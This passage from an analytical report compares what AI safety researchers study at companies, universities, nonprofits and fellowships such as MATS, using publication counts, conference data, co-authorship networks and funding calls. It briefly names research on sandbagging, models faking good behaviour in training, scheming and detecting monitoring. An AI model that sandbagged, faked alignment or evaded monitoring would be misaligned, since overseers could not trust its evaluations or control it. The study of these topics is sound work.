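These researchers changed topic without changing employer, so sorting at hiring cannot explain the change. The model of Aghion and colleagues would predict it, because managers in that model direct research more closely as it gets nearer to a product. But Shah and Farquhar give reasons that concern the research itself. They think current models now resemble the systems that could soon speed up AI research, so work on aligning current models should carry over to those systems, and that there may be little time left. An academic with the same beliefs might have made the same move. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long known for agent foundations, also moved away from that work because it doubted that results would come in time. It has no product to sell, so at least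 some of the shift away from theory has nothing to do with working for a company.

### The safety share of everything the companies publish

All these counts cover only safety research. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, by Lennart Finke, estimates what share of each company's published research is about safety. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. He gave a Google language model only the titles, and it estimated the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted an item as safety if its safety probability rounded up to one, and then fitted a trend line for each company.

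The share of Anthropic's research devoted to safety fell steadily, while OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. Finke concluded that someone judging OpenAI and Anthropic only on their current output might rank them equally. The 90 per cent confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, so the ranking was uncertain from the start.

The fall at Anthropic may appear only because Finke left out the company's alignment blog. A commenter pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only there. The blog has 11 entries for 2024 and 37 for 2025, so leaving it out removes the most safety work in the years when the share appears to fall. Suppose the main site had 40 posts in 2025, 12 of them on safety, which is 30 per cent. If another 25 safety posts appeared only on the alignment blog, the share across both sites would be 37 of 65, or 57 per cent. Finke accepted the point and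 said the analysis needed a second version.

Finke also named the unequal units as the biggest fault. Google DeepMind's index lists papers, while the items from OpenAI and Anthropic are posts that someone chose to put on the company's website, and OpenAI seems more selective than Anthropic. Other sources count differently. Arb Research lists 21 safety outputs for Anthropic in 2025, 14 for Google DeepMind and 13 for OpenAI, while Anthropic's alignment blog alone has 35 research entries for that year. Google DeepMind also publishes much research in biology and other sciences, which lowers its safety share even if its language-model staff spend as much time on safety as their competitors do.

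The most damaging objection is that companies publish little of their research on making language models more capable. Suppose a company runs 20 safety projects and 180 capabilities projects, and publishes 16 papers from each group. Safety makes up 50 per cent of its papers but only 10 per cent of its projects. If the company then publishes half as many capabilities papers, safety's share of its papers rises to 67 per cent, even though its research hasn't changed. A rising share such as OpenAI's could therefore mean that the company is doing more safety research or that it is publishing less of its other work. Finke replied that successful results would surely appear after some months, and the commenter answered that companies rarely share research that improves their best models.

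Some safety research goes unpublished as well. In *Announcing: OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*, a member of the alignment team recalled finding more safety research inside the company than expected, much of it too short or informal for the main blog. *Hello World*, the new blog's first post, says the blog will include work that would not otherwise have been published. A count of OpenAI's safety publications that includes the blog will therefore show a jump when the blog opened, even if the company was doing no more safety research than before.

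Weighting papers by quality would not solve the problem either. *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024* describes a plan to have safety researchers score each paper so that the companies could be compared fairly. The plan was dropped largely because scorers would be hard to find. The list also expresses doubt about what the scores would show, because valuable output is mostly a sign that good researchers want to work at a company.

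## Safety papers at conferences and who writes with whom

Company research pages are hard to compare because each company decides what to post. Conference papers are easier to compare because outside reviewers choose them by much the same process wherever the authors work. In 2026 one team had a language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. The model labelled 2,328 of them, or 4.2 per cent, as AI safety. That share grew from 0.3 per cent (nine papers) in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026, not counting that year's NeurIPS.

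### Few papers on theory or governance

The model also assigned each safety paper one of 17 topics. Silva and Oduro did much the same with their 2,182 safety papers from ten conferences.

| Topic | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) | 286 | 422 |
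| Dangerous-capability tests | 55 | 11 |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 37 |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 21 |
| Control | 9 | 2 |
| Model organisms | 5 | 3 |

The first four topics make up 73 per cent of the papers in one collection and 78 per cent in the other. Agent foundations and governance each make up between 1 and 2 per cent. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both teams used models from the same company, DeepSeek, and both collections include papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

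These proportions are a poor guide to what people in the field do. Nearly half of the people in the 2025 headcount estimate did non-technical work, but about one conference paper in ninety is on governance, probably because policy researchers rarely submit their reports to machine-learning conferences.

Some of the companies' research also doesn't appear at conferences. The larger count includes only five papers on model organisms at three conferences over eight years, fewer than Anthropic has posted on its alignment blog since January 2025. Other model organism papers may have been counted under another topic, such as deception, but the blog is the better place to look for this work.

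### Who leads the papers and who appears on them

The three-conference study then searched the safety papers' first pages and acknowledgements for names from a list of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders, and used a language model to check each match. Of the roughly 2,300 papers whose full text it could find, about 600 had a verified link to a name on the list.

The ranking of organisations depends on how papers are attributed. When the team credited each paper to one lead organisation, the MATS fellowship came first with 48 papers, followed by Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. When it counted every paper with at least one author from an organisation, Google DeepMind had 107 papers, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Other organisations therefore led 65 of Google DeepMind's 107 papers, or 61 per cent. OpenAI was not in the top three by lead organisation, so it led at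 most 42 papers, and others led at least 32 of its 74.

The leadership rule also favours organisations outside the companies. A company was credited with a paper only if its own staff led it, while a fellowship was credited if the paper acknowledged it. The team says its model also applied the rule loosely to Mila, crediting it with some papers that its members had only co-written or mentored.

The team reported topics and organisations separately, so its totals cannot show whether company papers cover different topics. Its data files are public, so someone could combine the two. I expect the result would be useful for interpretability and nearly useless for theory. The three companies appear on at most 232 papers, about 10 per cent of the total. If their staff wrote about agent foundations as often as everyone else, they would appear on about three of the 27 papers, with roughly a 6 per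 cent chance of appearing on none. Finding no company papers on theory would therefore be weak evidence that companies neglect it. The same assumption gives about 65 of the 657 interpretability papers, so a difference of 20 in either direction would be unlikely to be due to chance.

Most of the field's growth at conferences comes from people with no link to the listed organisations. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 were linked to one of these organisations, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Many of the newcomers are presumably university researchers who do not think of themselves as part of a safety community, so an "academic" group drawn from conference papers may differ a great deal from the academics on the headcount lists.

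The definition of safety also affects which companies are counted. The Emerging Technology Observatory, whose definition includes far more technical work, credits Carnegie Mellon with 646 safety articles from 2019 to 2024 and Tsinghua University with 588. Its ten most prolific companies include IBM, Amazon, Tencent and the engineering firm Bosch, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. We could therefore learn very little about frontier developers from a gap between industry and universities in data like these.

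Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, is the most commonly acknowledged funder, with 120 papers, followed by the Long-Term Future Fund with 10 and the Future of Life Institute with 8. Open Philanthropy appears on more conference safety papers than any single company. If its grants favour certain topics, researchers at different employers could study similar things. The team estimates that it missed about 10 per cent of the links to organisations, so these figures are probably a little low.

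### A fall in theory that nobody's employer caused

Agent foundations made up 17.6 per cent of Silva and Oduro's safety papers in 2020 and 0.6 per cent in 2025. Companies were hiring many more safety researchers over those years, but that doesn't by itself show that they drew people away from theory.

Theory fell from 17.6 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 per cent in 2025, but the number of theory papers didn't fall. There were six out of 34 in 2020 and about eight out of 1,282 in 2025. Silva and Oduro mark the early shares as unstable. Theory's share shrank because a great many people arrived to do other work, especially attacking language models and building defences for them. The group of topics that includes interpretability also fell as a share of safety papers, from 56 to 33 per cent, while growing from 19 papers to more than 400.

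A trend like this can produce an apparent employer effect out of nothing. Suppose theory is 20 per cent of everyone's safety papers in 2020 and 5 per cent of everyone's in 2025, and that a company publishes most of its papers in the later year:

| | University | Company |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 20 of 100 on theory | 4 of 20 on theory |
| 2025 | 5 of 100 on theory | 9 of 180 on theory |
| Both years together | 25 of 200 (12.5%) | 13 of 200 (6.5%) |

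The company looks half as interested in theory, even though the two had the same interests in each year. Real comparisons could be misleading in the same way, because Anthropic only began in 2021 and frontier developers' safety teams have grown quickly. Comparing papers from the same year avoids this problem.

The field-wide trend can also hide a real effect of joining a company. If a theorist joined a company in 2020 and had switched to experiments by 2025, the switch would look like part of a general movement, because theory's share of the field fell by 17 percentage points. But theorists who did not join companies may well have kept doing theory, and the fall may be almost entirely due to newcomers. A difference-in-differences study should therefore compare the person who moved with others who were already doing theory in 2020, not with the whole field in 2025.

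### Theory on forums

Theorists have long published in places that conference counts do not cover. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, collected the alignment literature up to 2022. Their two largest sources were arXiv and the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post and debate essays. They used software to represent the content of each title and abstract as 768 numbers, then grouped similar articles into five clusters.

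Kirchner and colleagues named the five clusters after skimming the articles. The clusters covered the alignment of systems that act in an environment, the alignment of tools such as language models, the learning of human values, governance, and "alignment foundations", which is close to what this report counts as theory. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, their summary, reports that most of the foundations work appeared on the Alignment Forum and that a small number of people wrote a large share of it. It also reports that the foundations cluster contained most of the field's seminal work but had few connections to the applied clusters.

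Some of that separation may come from the method. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that the different formats of forum posts and academic papers affected the numbers their software assigned, so it could have grouped some forum posts together because they read like forum posts. When they later added arXiv papers they had missed, the new papers filled part of the gap between foundations and work on systems that act. Still, I doubt that formatting explains all of the separation, because the most prolific authors also differed strongly from cluster to cluster. The one exception was Stuart Armstrong, who published in all five.

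That pattern suggests that topics are tied to particular people, as sorting would predict. But it is not evidence against an employer effect, because Kirchner and colleagues did not compare employers, and the writers in one cluster may have had the same employer.

*Unintentional AI safety research* cites a 2022 survey by Thibodeau and colleagues in which about half of the respondents called the Alignment Forum their main platform for sharing research. Independent researchers probably have the least reason to also submit to conferences, because they don't need publications for tenure and a forum post reaches the readers they want.

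If nonprofit researchers send less of their theory than their experimental work to conferences, conference data will understate how much theory they do. Suppose they produce 100 pieces of work in a year, 40 of them theory, and send 45 of the 60 experimental pieces to conferences but only 5 of the theoretical ones. Theory is then 40 per cent of their work but 10 per cent of their conference papers. If company staff produce hardly any theory, conference data will show a gap of about 10 points where the real one is closer to 40. For theory, then, publication counts may understate the difference between companies and outsiders, although the usual worry is that they exaggerate it.

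Reading lists can be biased the other way, towards the companies. Kirchner and colleagues started from the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, which a commenter complained leaned heavily towards large organisations. The database included the paper AugMix, which had DeepMind co-authors, but left out another paper by the same first author from the same year, which had four times as many citations and no DeepMind co-authors. One pair of papers is weak evidence, but compilers may well notice a paper sooner when it has a famous company's name on it.

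### Safety and ethics

Governance research is more common at conferences than the safety topic counts suggest, because much of it is classified as ethics. Silva and Oduro's model put 183 papers on governance and law under ethics and 21 on policy and governance under safety. Papers on audits split similarly, with 178 under ethics and 13 under safety. Comparing employers on the safety papers alone would therefore leave out most of the governance work.

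Researchers disagree about which papers count as safety research. Silva and Oduro matched their papers with those in Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship study. They counted only 27 per cent of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety as safety under their own definition, and classed most of the rest as reliability or general machine learning. Agreement was much higher for ethics, at 81 per cent.

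The two communities were also far apart on a second measure in Roytburg and Miller's study. Only 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were within five co-authors of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

Their claim that a handful of people hold the two communities together is less convincing. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors were on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure was still 53 per cent when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled. Most of the concentration therefore comes from co-authorship patterns in general, because a few very prolific people will connect almost any two groups.

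The separation extends to what the papers discuss. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh had a language model score 3,555 safety and ethics papers on how much each engaged with the other field and how much it combined the two fields' ideas. They classed 95.4 per cent as disengaged. Three-quarters of the ethics papers never referred to safety, and 60 per cent of the safety papers never referred to ethics. The scores need some caution because the researchers' own scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's, and agreement improved after they had read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores.

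A bigger problem with using this collection to study employers is that where a person works partly determines whether their paper counts as safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took their ethics papers from two conferences, but no peer-reviewed conference is devoted only to safety, so they relied partly on their list of 35 labs to find safety papers. A finding that employees of those labs mostly study safety topics would therefore be partly circular.

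### What joint papers do to a comparison

A group of social science doctoral students mapped the co-authors of 200 well-known safety papers from 2015 to 2025 and posted the results as *What holds AI safety together?*. The papers had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and more than 95 per cent of the authors belonged to a single connected network. The students calculated each author's betweenness, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest chain of co-authors between two others. Fewer than 10 per cent of authors had more than one affiliation across the papers, but they made up over 60 per cent of those above the 75th percentile of betweenness.

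The second figure must describe fewer than a quarter of the 1,815 authors. A quarter would be about 454 people, and 60 per cent of them would be 272, but fewer than 182 authors had several affiliations. The top group therefore had about 300 members at most. The likely reason is that most authors appear on a single paper. Their betweenness is always zero, because their co-authors are already linked to one another, and hundreds of tied zeros would push the 75th percentile down to zero or close to it.

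The finding is also weaker because a person needs at least two papers both to have different affiliations on different papers and to score above zero, so some of the association is automatic. A fairer test would compare people who changed affiliation with people who wrote as many papers and stayed where they were. The overlap does not affect the students' observation that most authors with several affiliations moved in mid-career, and were not simply graduate students who took company jobs. The employer named on one of these people's papers shows only where they worked at the time.

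The students also describe the companies as insular. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind wrote more of the 200 papers than any other institutions but ranked well below elite universities on a measure that rewards links to other well-connected institutions. In the conference count, by contrast, outsiders led most of Google DeepMind's papers. Both findings may be accurate for their samples. The students chose papers that people in the field consider canonical, partly from expert reading lists, and a company's landmark paper is often a large in-house project. An ordinary conference paper with one company co-author would rarely make such a list.

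Fellowships complicate the sample further. A commenter pointed out that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers and that fellowship programmes draw their mentors from other institutions. The students agreed that fellows might also list their graduate programme as their affiliation, so work done alongside company staff would count as university work.

In AI research generally, company staff write with academics more often than not. In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) sorted about 127,000 AI papers posted on arXiv from 2021 to 2025 by author affiliation. For 2025 they identified 18,335 papers by academics alone, 2,594 by company researchers alone and 7,441 by both, and left 16,462 unclassified. Among the classified papers, about 74 per cent of company papers had an academic co-author, compared with 29 per cent of academic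 papers that had a company co-author.

Maganur and Kejriwal nevertheless conclude that collaboration is low. They compare the share of joint papers with the share that would arise if authors formed teams at random. If academics make up a fraction p of all authors and company staff the rest, a team of k people is mixed with probability

1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ

If academics made up 80 per cent of authors and teams of five formed at random, about 67 per cent of papers (1 − 0.328 − 0.0003) would have both academic and company authors. The actual share was far below that in every major subfield. Academics are so numerous that they can mostly write with one another while still appearing on most company papers.

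Joint papers are common enough that the attribution rule can determine the result of a comparison between sectors. Google DeepMind led 42 conference papers and was a partner on 65 others. If, purely for illustration, 21 of the first group and 13 of the second were about interpretability, the lead rule would put half of the company's papers on interpretability, against 28 per cent of safety papers overall, suggesting a strong preference. Under the any-affiliation rule, the share would be 34 of 107, or 32 per cent, and the preference would almost disappear.

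Leaving out the joint papers removes the researchers whose interests overlap, so the two remaining groups will probably look more different than the sectors really are. Counting each joint paper in both groups makes them look more alike. Reporting the joint papers as a third group is the most honest option, although it will still rarely be clear from the list of authors who chose the topic.

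## Money, fellowships and access to models outside the companies

Researchers outside the companies can only run the experiments that their models, computers and grants allow. If those limits determine what they study, two outsiders with the same access should study similar things, whether they work at a university or live on a grant.

### What each kind of access allows

Developers of closed models keep the weights private. These are the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Most outsiders reach these models through a paid interface that takes in and returns text. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on AI companies, calls this black-box access. White-box access adds the weights and the model's internal activity. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, source code, logs and "helpful-only" models, which follow instructions without the usual refusals.

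Anyone can download an open-weight model, look inside it and retrain it. The choice of model therefore limits the topic:

| What the outsider has | Topics it allows | Topics it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Paid interface to a closed model | Attacks on safeguards, tests of dangerous abilities, studies of how consistently a model behaves | Interpretability of that model |
| Open-weight model | Interpretability, unlearning, deliberately faulty models | Direct findings about closed models |
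| Special access to a closed model | Tests without safeguards, sometimes custom training | Whatever the developer won't permit |
| Public documents only | Theory, most governance research | Experiments |

According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), white-box access has been most useful on open-weight models, where it helped researchers find harmful behaviour, vulnerabilities and possible sandbagging (when a model deliberately does badly on a test). As of January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried it on closed models.

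Outside researchers can study most safety topics on some model, but they can rarely examine the internals of the strongest ones. They also lack usage logs, and Strauss and colleagues complain that these stay inside the companies. Without logs, a university could study how volunteers come to depend on a chatbot, but it couldn't measure how common such dependence is among millions of users.

Special access also gives companies some influence over people they don't employ. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that access depends on the developer's discretion, and Strauss and colleagues write that academic partnerships usually come with tight limits and require company approval before publication. Outsiders who want more access than the paid interface provides therefore have a reason to propose research the company will like.

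### Computing power at universities

In April 2024, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers, most of them doctoral students, at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). The typical respondent could use four GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) for days at a time, and 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. Some waited two or three days for a free GPU. One American liberal arts college had only four GPUs, all in a single desktop computer.

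Fifty volunteers recruited through social media and academic chat channels are a small and possibly unrepresentative sample, but *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (November 2026) still relies on a 2024 survey with the same figures. It also reports that about 71 per cent of the users of shared national computing from 2014 to 2023 came from the most research-intensive American universities, so public computers haven't done much for smaller institutions.

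Four GPUs are enough for a good deal of safety research. Between 70 and 80 per cent of respondents used theirs for jobs such as running models, adjusting existing ones and training small ones. Fifty-seven per cent used them to analyse models, and 17 per cent reported training models with fewer than a billion parameters from scratch.

Khandelwal and colleagues also timed a few steps of such training and extrapolated to estimate how long a full run would take. They used Pythia, a family of open language models that researchers often study. With four A100s, data-centre GPUs that cost about $19,000 each, the one-billion-parameter version would take 18 days and the 6.9-billion version 170 days. A university group could therefore test a new training method on a small model, but would struggle to show that it works on a larger one.

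*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), an earlier survey, suggests that computing power matters less than people assume. It received 410 complete and 123 partial responses from American AI researchers in 2022. Ninety per cent rated talent as very or extremely important to their most significant project, compared with 52 per cent for large amounts of computing. Academic and industry researchers reported similar GPU-hours for their most demanding projects, although academics may have used slower chips. Academics were more likely to say that their computing needs had outgrown their access.

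But the survey can't rule out a large effect on topics. In an AIhub interview, *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research* (2024), its researchers suggested that academics with little computing power had already settled into subfields and projects that didn't need much. Anyone who never considered training a large model wouldn't report giving up on it. The survey also dates from 2022, before most of the growth in safety research on language models.

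### Interpretability as a test

If access determines what researchers study, we would expect universities to specialise in interpretability. Researchers can do it on small open-weight models, and one branch uses "toy models", tiny systems built to show a single effect. David Bau's interpretability lab at Northeastern University partly fits this pattern. According to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), researchers there each have roughly one GPU for trying out ideas and share a handful of eight-GPU machines with the rest of the university. For its largest experiments, the lab uses nonprofit clusters with dozens of such machines.

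Interpretability is about equally common in company papers, conference papers and fellowship projects. It made up 24 per cent of the company papers that Delaney and colleagues collected and 28 per cent of the conference safety papers, few of which have a company author. It also made up 31 per cent of projects in the Winter 2026 cohort of the MATS fellowship programme. The three collections define interpretability somewhat differently, but there is no sign that universities specialise in it because it is cheap.

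Companies with similar resources also study different things: Anthropic wrote most of the company interpretability papers. Access explains the small amount of theory even less well. Theory needs no GPUs, yet agent foundations makes up only about 1 per cent of conference safety papers. That is partly because theorists publish elsewhere, but a shortage of computing power has not pushed academics into theory in large numbers.

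Access to models may affect which questions researchers ask within a topic more than which topic they choose. A university group and a company team can both study how a model represents deception, but only the company team can check whether the findings hold in the model it is about to release.

### What funders ask for

In 2025 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which 120 of the conference safety papers acknowledge, published *A Call for AI Safety Research*. It offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 research areas. It marked eight as favourites and three as areas where it would set a high bar.

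All eight favourites involve language models. They include finding inputs that make a model misbehave, testing control measures, studying models that fake good behaviour during training, and putting interpretability to practical use. The three high-bar areas are new model designs that would be easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. One theoretical topic, why models generalise well or badly from their training, is neither a favourite nor a high-bar area. Agent foundations is not among the 21 areas, though the call allowed some projects outside them.

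In the call, the funder told applicants considering several areas to avoid those with a high bar for funding and ideally choose one it favoured. Grants would range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for cloud computing, access to paid models or a new professor's lab. Applicants who chose a favoured topic could therefore also get around the shortage of GPUs.

Open Philanthropy said that its list of topics leaned towards areas its grant evaluators knew and did not rank topics by objective importance. A few people's expertise could therefore influence what many university and nonprofit researchers study. But the list doesn't show how much anyone changed their research. A professor who already studied attacks on language models could have applied without changing their work, in which case the funder was selecting researchers who already worked on its topics, much as an employer does.

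The list omits governance, but the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, published a separate call for governance projects, *Request for Proposals*, with a deadline in January 2026.

### MATS

MATS pays its fellows independently of any company, and it gives them more computing power than most academics seem to have. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month, plus up to $16,000 a month for computing in technical tracks and $8,000 in others. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that reserving eight A100s in the cloud for five years costs about $650,000. At that rate, $16,000 a month would rent about 12 A100s, three times as many as the typical academic in their study could use. Short rentals may cost more per chip, and prices have changed since 2024.

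At the end of the Winter 2026 programme, 87 fellows presented their projects as posters, which MATS (2026) sorted into six categories:

| Category | Posters | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 17 | 31% | Whether a model's written reasoning reveals what it is thinking |
| Oversight and control | 13 | 24% | Whether models can tell when someone is monitoring them |
| Governance and strategy | 8 | 15% | An audit of AI companies against the EU's code of practice |
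| Agency | 6 | 11% | How an agent that distrusts its future self can get stuck |
| Evaluations | 6 | 11% | Traps in realistic code that tempt a model to scheme |
| Security | 4 | 7% | An AI agent that enters hacking contests |

Governance and the theory of agents together make up a quarter of the posters, compared with about 2 per cent of conference safety papers. So fellows do study topics that companies might neglect, including how well companies follow the rules. The categories are loose, though, and one governance project was an experiment on how language models behave as hiring assistants.

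Mentors have a good deal of control over which project a fellow ends up with. In the Autumn 2026 programme, the "Anthropic Stream" covered a range of experimental work on language models. According to MATS, the stream's mentors pitch projects, and fellows may pitch their own. Fellows have about a week to try projects before stating their preferences. The person who pitched a project becomes its primary mentor and the main decision-maker on its milestones. MATS says the same arrangement was called the "megastream" in the summer, when researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and the nonprofit Redwood Research all pitched projects.

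Mentors outside the companies also influence what fellows study. One mentor, who builds cybersecurity benchmarks, sets the research direction and lets fellows decide how to pursue it. At the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does mathematical work on neural networks, the mentor and fellow choose a project that fits the center's goals. A biosecurity mentor gives fellows wide latitude. A fellow's topic therefore seems to depend more on the mentor than on whether the fellow counts as independent.

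MATS has more mentors for experiments than for theory or policy. For Winter 2027, its *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists 37 mentors or teams on the empirical track, 12 on policy and governance, and 6 on theory. Four of the six on theory are also on the empirical track. The programme's length may favour experiments too, since MATS expects many theory fellows to keep refining their results after it ends. Programme staff have some influence over the balance. Besides cutting back interpretability, MATS planned after its 2023–24 winter cohort to support governance mentors.

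Applicants already lean the same way, however. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage* counts 2,203 applications for Summer 2026 and 126 offers. Applicants could choose several tracks:

| Track | Share of applicants choosing it | Share of people with offers who had chosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 76% | 85% |
| Theory | 31% | 29% |
| Policy and strategy | 20% | 13% |
| Technical governance | 17% | 16% |
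| Compute infrastructure | 13% | 5% |

Selection increased the tilt towards experiments by nine percentage points, but most of the tilt was already present among applicants. That looks like sorting, although applicants may have chosen the empirical track because they knew it had the most places.

The scoring for the empirical track also rewarded applicants who had already worked on relevant topics. Research skills made up half of the score, technical skills 35 per cent and soft skills 15 per cent. MATS then multiplied the research part by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams they wanted, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant. Someone with 80 points on every part would score 80 with direct experience and 64 with distant experience. References from AI safety organisations predicted selection better than other references, according to MATS (2026).

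### Anthropic's fellows programme

Anthropic runs its own fellowship, which it launched as a pilot for 10 to 15 people who would spend six months on safety research with mentors from the company. Fellows were not officially employees, but Anthropic said they would work full-time with its researchers and aimed for each to produce a paper as first or joint first author. A rule that classifies papers by their first author could therefore count such a paper as independent research.

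Anthropic highlights three past projects from its fellowship, all experimental. One tested whether AI agents could find exploitable flaws in blockchain contracts, and the agents found $4.6 million worth. Another showed that a model can pass on traits to a second model through hidden signals in the data it generates. The third was about tracing the internal workings of openly available models, which a university group could also study. For that project at least, the fellowship probably contributed mainly mentoring and money.

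The programme has since widened. A notice from USC Viterbi (2026), an engineering school, lists five tracks for the cohort expected in January 2027: AI safety, AI security, machine-learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and the Anthropic Institute, which covers economics and policy. The systems and reinforcement-learning tracks need not involve safety, so it would be wrong to count every Anthropic fellow as a safety researcher. Through the Institute track, company mentors may now also shape some outside governance research.

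### Why independent researchers are a poor control group

A study of how companies change their researchers' topics would ideally compare those researchers with people whom companies do not influence, but companies influence many independent researchers too. Suppose that half of all safety researchers would do experiments if companies had no influence. Companies raise the share to 90 per cent among their staff, and company mentors raise it to 75 per cent among outsiders. The gap between the two groups is then only 15 percentage points, although companies have raised the share among their own staff by 40 points. If mentors raised the share among outsiders to 90 per cent, there would be no gap, and companies would appear to have no influence.

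Funders can have a similar effect without any company being involved. If a grant-maker that supports only outsiders prefers experiments, it narrows the gap.

The gap between what company researchers and outsiders study can also overstate how far companies have changed their own staff's topics. Outsiders may deliberately pick topics that companies neglect, and some funders may pay them to. Google DeepMind's grants for multi-agent research, for instance, support outside work on risks that no single company has much reason to study. If outsiders moved from experiments into theory or governance because companies had experiments covered, the gap would widen even if company staff had not changed topics.

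Fellowships, like the prospect of a company job, make it harder to tell sorting from direction. If a theorist in the Anthropic Stream takes up an experiment that a company researcher pitched, and then joins Anthropic, a before-and-after study would count her as sorting because her topic changed before she was hired. This path is probably common, since MATS says that people in that stream often end up at places such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and OpenAI. A study would need to start tracking researchers before the fellowship.

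MATS has the data for a better comparison. In Summer 2026 its mentors ranked 189 applicants, of whom 126 got offers and 63 were waitlisted. Each of the 189 had interested at least one mentor, and their applications record which tracks they wanted. If those with offers later did many more experiments than waitlisted applicants who had chosen the same tracks, the fellowship would be a likely cause. The comparison would be imperfect because mentors ranked the waitlisted applicants lower, and some of those applicants may have found a company mentor elsewhere.

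## Researchers who change employer

A researcher's gender, birthplace and doctoral training stay the same when she moves from a university to a company, so they can't be the reason her topics change soon after the move, even though they might explain why a company's staff differ from a university's. Nobody can assign researchers to employers at random, so following the same people from one job to the next is the best available way to tell whether employers change what researchers study or whether researchers with different interests end up at different employers. Three teams have done this for AI researchers in general. They measured how much people published, how often others cited that work and, in one case, which broad field it belonged to, but not whether anyone switched from theory to experiments.

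### Measuring the effect of a move

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change among similar people who did not join a company, and it works even when the two groups differed from the start. Suppose 100 academics join companies, while 100 others of the same age and field move to different universities. Someone then works out what share of each group's papers report empirical work on frontier models:

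| | Before the move | After the move | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined a company | 60% | 85% | +25 points |
| Moved to another university | 50% | 65% | +15 points |
| Gap | 10 points | 20 points | +10 points |

After the move, the company group is 20 points ahead, but it was already 10 points ahead beforehand, as sorting would predict. Its own share rose by 25 points, but 15 of those would probably have come anyway, because the university group changed by that much. The estimated effect of joining a company is therefore

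(85 − 60) − (65 − 50) = 10 points.

Researchers usually look at several earlier years to check the assumption that both groups would have changed equally without the move. If the gap between them stayed at 10 points for years, the assumption is believable. If it grew from 2 to 10 points in the three years before the move, the company group was already shifting towards experiments and may have continued to do so anyway. The check cannot account for a person who becomes excited about language models in the spring and takes a company job in the autumn because of it.

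The result also depends on the comparison group. People who never change jobs may be more settled in their topics than people who do, so two of the three teams compared researchers who joined companies with researchers who took new jobs in academia. But new assistant professors have to publish to get tenure, which gives them an unusually strong reason to write papers. The estimate is therefore the difference between two employers, each with its own pressures, rather than the effect of company pressure alone.

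### Companies hire people who already do the work

Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, found a growing net flow of AI researchers from universities to industry. Academics were more likely to move if they worked on deep learning or if their papers had more citations. Those who moved therefore already differed in topic from those who stayed, though deep learning is a very broad topic.

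Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, found the same pattern across a much wider range of computer science. They matched authors from 89 conferences with their online career profiles and followed about 150,000 people. Each AI paper that someone published before graduating was associated with a 0.5-percentage-point higher chance of a first job at a "top firm" (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM). The average chance was 7.7 per cent. Each paper in another area of computer science was associated with a slightly lower chance.

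People who publish on AI may be the ones who want to work at Google. To find out whether companies respond to the papers themselves, Miserocchi and colleagues used ICLR, a conference that makes both accepted and rejected papers public. Acceptance is partly luck for borderline papers. In a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, a second set of reviewers rejected 60 per cent of the papers that the first set had accepted.

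One study compared accepted and rejected authors among about 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020, giving more weight to the rejected authors who most resembled the accepted ones in referees' scores, age, gender, education and job history. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top firm by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two. Among students and postdocs, the effect reached 9.4 points after three years.

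Companies choose people partly by what they have published, and a safety researcher with accepted conference papers probably has an advantage over an equally able one who posts theory on a forum. That would favour experimental researchers in hiring even if no manager disliked theory. ICLR submissions can't be used to test this directly, since nearly everyone who submits there does machine learning.

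Treating the ICLR decision as a lottery for company jobs and comparing the later topics of accepted and rejected authors would not reveal the effect of those jobs, because acceptance moved only about 4 or 5 people in 100 into a top firm on average. If the job then changed the topic of half of them, the two groups would differ by about 2 percentage points. Acceptance might also affect topics directly, by encouraging people to stay on the accepted paper's topic.

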